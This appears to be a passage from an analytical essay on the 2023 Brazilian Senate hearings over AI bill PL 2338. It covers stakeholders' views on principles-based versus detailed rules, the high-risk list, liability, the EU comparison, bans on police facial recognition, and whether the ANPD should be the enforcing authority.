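The software association Abes made the broadest case against the bill. Loren Spíndola, who led its AI working group, asked on 24 October how anyone could regulate a technology without knowing what it would be tomorrow. She wanted a law of principles, with specific rules added as needed. Until then, she argued, people harmed by AI could rely on the consumer, civil and criminal codes and the LGPD. She called the bill's governance rules too prescriptive and worried about their cost to start-ups and small companies, though she gave no estimate.

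She also said at that hearing that there would be no ChatGPT if the bill had already been in force (Senado Federal, *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). This seems inconsistent with the bill's text, which does not ban chatbots and barely addresses general-purpose systems. Wimmer replied that regulatory sandboxes exist to reconcile innovation with protection, and mentioned that the ANPD had just opened a consultation on an AI sandbox. Spíndola congratulated her on the consultation.

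Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer at the Casa da Moeda, Brazil's state mint, had more precise objections. Pacheco had claimed that there was no trade-off between protecting rights and promoting innovation. Ferreira pointed to two trade-offs in the technology itself:

- A model often discriminates because its training data contain too few people from some groups. To correct this, developers need more data on race and other sensitive traits, which data protection law restricts. He suggested adding a legal basis for such use to the LGPD.
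- The most accurate models can have billions of parameters and be very hard to explain. If the law demands more explanation, developers may have to use models that work less well.

He also thought the bill should regulate risk rather than a particular technology. An employer could program a simple system to reject every woman of childbearing age, and in his view the bill would not cover it because the system neither learns nor reasons. That is debatable, since the bill's definition includes systems built on logical rules, but a simple filter that infers nothing might well fall outside it. He proposed keeping principles in the law and leaving detailed rules to each sector's regulator, which could update them without a new vote in Congress.

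The jurists had answered the general argument for principles a week earlier. According to Senado Federal, Bioni said that a principle of non-discrimination would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency or impact assessments to put it into practice. Alves said that Brazilians often interpret even a perfectly clear law differently from what it says, so a vague one would leave a dangerous amount of room for interpretation. But if clear rules fail to bind people, adding more may not help much. Alves also considered the question of whether to regulate closed, because the Chamber had already passed a bill.

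Maranhão conceded more than his colleagues. He said that supporters of PL 21/2020 feared detailed rules would hold back investment and supporters of PL 2338 feared vague ones would, but that neither bill dealt with the actual obstacles. The commission had considered rules on investment and left them out. He now wanted them added, including more flexible public procurement of AI, public money for large projects and easier cooperation between universities and industry. His concern was foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and he wanted Brazil to do more than apply other countries' models.

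On 1 November, Bruno Jorge Soares of the ABDI, an industrial development agency linked to the federal government, similarly asked for regulation to come with support for research and innovation. His reason was that the agency's surveys suggested only 2 percent of Brazilian industrial companies had reached "industry 4.0", the stage of manufacturing that makes full use of AI.

The larger companies' opposition became more visible later. By December 2024 the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta were resisting the bill, according to Brasil de Fato.

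### The high-risk list

On 26 October, Adriana Rollo of I2AI, an international AI association, told the committee about a Brazilian start-up's system that reads medical reports and exams to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. The system does not make the diagnosis, and Rollo said it posed zero risk, yet the bill would classify it as high-risk simply because it belongs to health care. She also described a robot that finds pests in crops and sprays only the affected area, and thought it might count as an autonomous vehicle.

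The first example is better. The health entry on the list is broad, but "zero risk" goes too far, because a patient would wait longer if the system overlooked her report. The robot would be high-risk only if it could injure people.

Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, made the same point more generally, arguing that an activity may be dangerous without the whole area being so. She wanted the courts taken off the list because they need AI to deal with their backlog, and noted that the technology could help release prisoners on the day their sentences end. She also thought the bill wrongly assumed that people can trace everything an AI system does, and blamed this mistake on the lack of scientists on the commission.

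Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, a member of the council that oversees Brazil's courts, was less worried about the bill. He told the committee on 1 November that the courts planned to have AI draft decisions for judges to review. He asked the senators not to rule anything out, but thought the bill worked very well for this purpose. He also wanted the public official who uses such a system to be responsible for what it produces, so that somebody would really check the drafts.

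Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, proposed replacing the list's logic with a scale. The law would become stricter the more a system replaces human decisions, from restaurant recommendations to robotic surgery. Systems that only recommend would face no special requirements. This is simple, but it would miss some of the cases that worried the jurists. For example, a recruiter who sees only the ten CVs that a system recommends still makes the final decision, but the system has already excluded the other applicants.

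Bioni had defended the bill's approach with an example from recruitment. A company might use much the same technology to screen CVs and to run a chatbot on its website, he said, but screening CVs affects access to work and so needs more care. Aranha replied on 26 October with an example from health. Even in the United States, which regulates AI more lightly, the agency that approves medical devices asks where the data came from, how the developer tested the system and when a human must supervise it. The example shows that such questions are not peculiar to Europe, but the agency regulates a single sector, which is the approach Ferreira and Rollo wanted.

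### Rights, liability and the companies in between

The bill's rights chapter drew a different objection from Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer and trade policy. In Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Marcela Mattiuzzo accepted regulation by risk but objected that people have the same rights whatever a system's risk. Aranha answered that rights are general by nature and that the duties they create vary with a system's impact. For example, if an algorithm sets a worker's pay, the worker must be able to know how much a job will pay. The bill partly supports Aranha, since people can contest only results that have legal effects or affect them significantly, but the right to know about an AI system beforehand has no such limit.

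The dispute over liability was more serious because it could decide who pays. Rollo compared AI to a knife, saying that nobody sues Tramontina, the manufacturer, if somebody stabs a person in the street. But the bill already lets a provider escape liability by proving that a third party was solely to blame, so the comparison is a weak argument against it.

Her point about contracts between companies is stronger, and Ferreira had made a similar one two days before. Public bodies and companies that sell to consumers were already strictly liable under Brazilian law, so the bill would mainly affect others, such as a tiny company that sells a biometric system to a large one. The large company would ordinarily have to prove fault, but the bill would remove that requirement, even though the large company might be far richer and have its own lawyers to negotiate the contract. Ferreira's other example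 was medicine. A drug company is not liable for a side effect that it disclosed and the regulator accepted, but he feared that the bill would make a medical AI company liable for every wrong prediction, even if its system made fewer mistakes than doctors.

Azevedo and colleagues considered the same question from the victim's side and criticised PL 21/2020 for making victims prove fault even when the systems are so complex that their own developers cannot always predict what they will do. This is a good reason to help a consumer or a patient, but a weaker reason to help a large company that bought the system.

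None of the five jurists at the October hearing defended strict liability as such. Mendes said the law must always hold a person or company responsible, never the AI system. Sombra suggested labels or watermarks to show what each developer in a chain had contributed, which could help limit each one's liability.

That chain was a problem for the bill, which recognises only providers and operators. Carlos Affonso de Souza spoke for Abranet, an internet association with more than 400 members, and asked where the developer of a foundation model such as GPT or Llama would fit when other companies train and adapt the model. Rollo added that "operator" already means something else in the LGPD, so a company could be an operator under one law and not under the other. Maranhão had described the same chain on 17 October, but did not think the definitions were crucial.

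### The comparison with Europe

In 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Susana Aires de Sousa, a law professor at Coimbra, described the proposal to the senators on 24 October. PL 2338 clearly resembles the proposal, which banned some uses, such as social scoring, applied most of its duties to a list of high-risk systems, and imposed few or none on the rest.

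Ferreira criticised the bill for copying Europe, which he said was in the "second division" of AI while the United States and China led the world. Spíndola named Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as other countries to learn from. Abraão Balbino e Silva of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, said that no Western country, including those in Europe, had yet adopted a general AI law, and warned that Brazil might regret hurrying.

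Silva's argument is more careful. Ferreira's ranking does not show that regulation put Europe behind, and the AI Act could not have done so because it was not yet law. The bill was also less of a copy than he suggested. Mattiuzzo, who criticized the rights chapter, believed that no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI. Aranha explained why the jurists had done so: the EU could leave such rights out of its AI Act because its data protection law and other rules already provided many of them, while Brazil lacked an equivalent set. The jurists had also warned against transplanting foreign rules, but Pacheco cut that sentence.

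Hélio Ferreira Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce told the senators that Canada's proposed AI law, like Europe's, increased duties with risk. He admired Canada for investing in research for years before turning to regulation. Mattiuzzo likewise wanted a national AI strategy to guide the law, and noted that the EU had adopted a coordinated plan in 2018, three years before proposing its AI Act. This is a fairer lesson from abroad than Ferreira's, and it matches what Maranhão said was missing from the bill.

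### Facial recognition and the coalition's other demands

Azevedo and colleagues supported PL 2338 because it combined risk-based regulation with protection of rights and gave people ways to contest AI systems. They considered it more responsible than the earlier bills, but wanted more debate on facial recognition, public security, the excessive-risk category and the competent authority.

They also proposed new wording article by article. The law's foundations would include protecting children, old people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups, and courts would presume that an individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party. Another principle would protect Brazil's cultural diversity, since training data tend to favour dominant ways of thinking. They wanted to delete the principle of traceability of decisions because readers might confuse it with proposals to trace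 people's messages.

The largest disagreement with the jurists was over police use of facial recognition, which the bill allowed under conditions. On 26 October, Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, another research group in the coalition, asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security and on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime. She argued that racism shapes Brazil's police and penal system, so the harm from these tools would far exceed any benefit. She added that the coalition's note also called for bans on credit scoring, autonomous lethal weapons and emotion recognition. The bill classed credit scoring as high-risk but did not ban it.

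Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis systems were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. They also refer to wrongful arrests in Brazil. Better software might reduce such errors, but it would not answer Rodrigues's argument, because police could still point an accurate system mostly at Black neighbourhoods.

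Mendes had used much the same evidence on 17 October. She cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90 percent of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. By the census categories in the coalition's note, about 56 percent of Brazilians are Black or mixed-race. The gap is large, but it does not show how many arrests were mistakes. Mendes concluded that these systems must be transparent and accountable, but she did not explain why that would be enough or why a ban would be wrong.

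Rodrigues got no direct answer on 26 October either. Aranha's ministry was responsible for public security as well as justice, but she had already given her main speech, and her closing remarks were about medical AI.

Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo, who co-wrote the note and heads Lapin, asked for more specific duties on the environment and work, both of which the bill already names among its foundations. She wanted companies to report the energy, water and equipment their systems use, and the regulator to be able to set limits. She mentioned a data centre under construction in Uruguay that would use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer's day, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use. She also wanted employees to help decide how algorithms manage them, perhaps through a council.

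### Who would enforce the law

The bill left the executive to choose the competent authority, and the ANPD sought the role. In *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) compared the bill with the LGPD, including their provisions on rights and high-risk systems. On 24 October, Wimmer presented a second analysis, Technical Note 16/2023, and argued in person for giving the ANPD the role.

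She began by noting that both texts give people rights to an explanation and a review of automated decisions, require impact assessments and reports of security incidents, and make the regulator consult the public before issuing rules. The ANPD had spent almost three years applying one law across the whole economy alongside regulators such as Anatel and the Central Bank. She argued that a central authority could do the same for AI and would spare companies conflicting interpretations.

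Wimmer's plan had four parts. The executive would set policy, including the national AI strategy, and the central authority would interpret and apply the law. Sector regulators would keep their powers and meet in a permanent forum, and an advisory council would represent society. The ANPD could be the central authority only if it gained the independence that other regulatory agencies have. Wimmer credited the bill to the commission of jurists in her presentation but did not mention that she had been a member.

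Silva, from another regulator, Anatel, disagreed. He said that Anatel had taken 25 years to build its expertise, that nobody could create a body able to supervise all of AI in one year, and that existing agencies already had the powers to deal with many of the risks. He thought it was backwards to choose who would certify AI systems before knowing which ones needed certification. Anatel had an interest in the matter, since it was investing in AI expertise and a strong central authority might limit its role.

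Ferreira objected on democratic grounds, arguing that elected politicians, not a regulator's technical staff, should coordinate policy across the state. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair and a former science minister, preferred a council of the existing sector regulators, perhaps housed in the president's institutional security office. On 26 October he said he would take the idea to Gomes.

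The jurists thought their critics had set up a false choice between central and sectoral regulation. Mendes described the bill's model as a hybrid, with a central body to coordinate and sector agencies to handle their own fields. Bioni agreed, though he wanted the law to set out in more detail how the central authority would account for its work. Azevedo also favoured a coordinating body, which she expected to bring order without taking powers from the sector agencies.

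Wimmer and Pontes disagreed less than they appeared to, since both wanted sector regulators to keep their powers. Their positions would differ in practice when regulators disagreed or when a system had no obvious regulator, as with software that screens job applicants. A central authority could act in either case, but a council's members would first have to agree. If a system had no obvious regulator, it's possible that no member would consider it their responsibility.

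The ANPD continued to press its claim in May 2024. ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on a new draft, described its role as leading. The Senate largely accepted this. The text it passed in December 2024 would create a national system for regulating AI, in which the ANPD would supervise state bodies, self-regulatory bodies and specialists, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, later welcomed the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD to coordinate it.

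The division of responsibilities between the regulators remained unclear. *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), from Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, asks whether the bill makes anyone a "residual regulator", responsible for whatever the sector agencies do not cover. It also asks how that role would fit with a power to set guidelines that those agencies must follow.

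In December 2025 the executive sent Congress its own bill on a national AI governance system, probably because Article 61 of the Constitution lets only the president introduce bills that create or reorganise federal bodies. If a senator's bill does so, the courts can strike down those provisions even after both houses have passed them. The jurists had reduced this risk by letting the executive name the authority, but the Senate named the ANPD in the bill.
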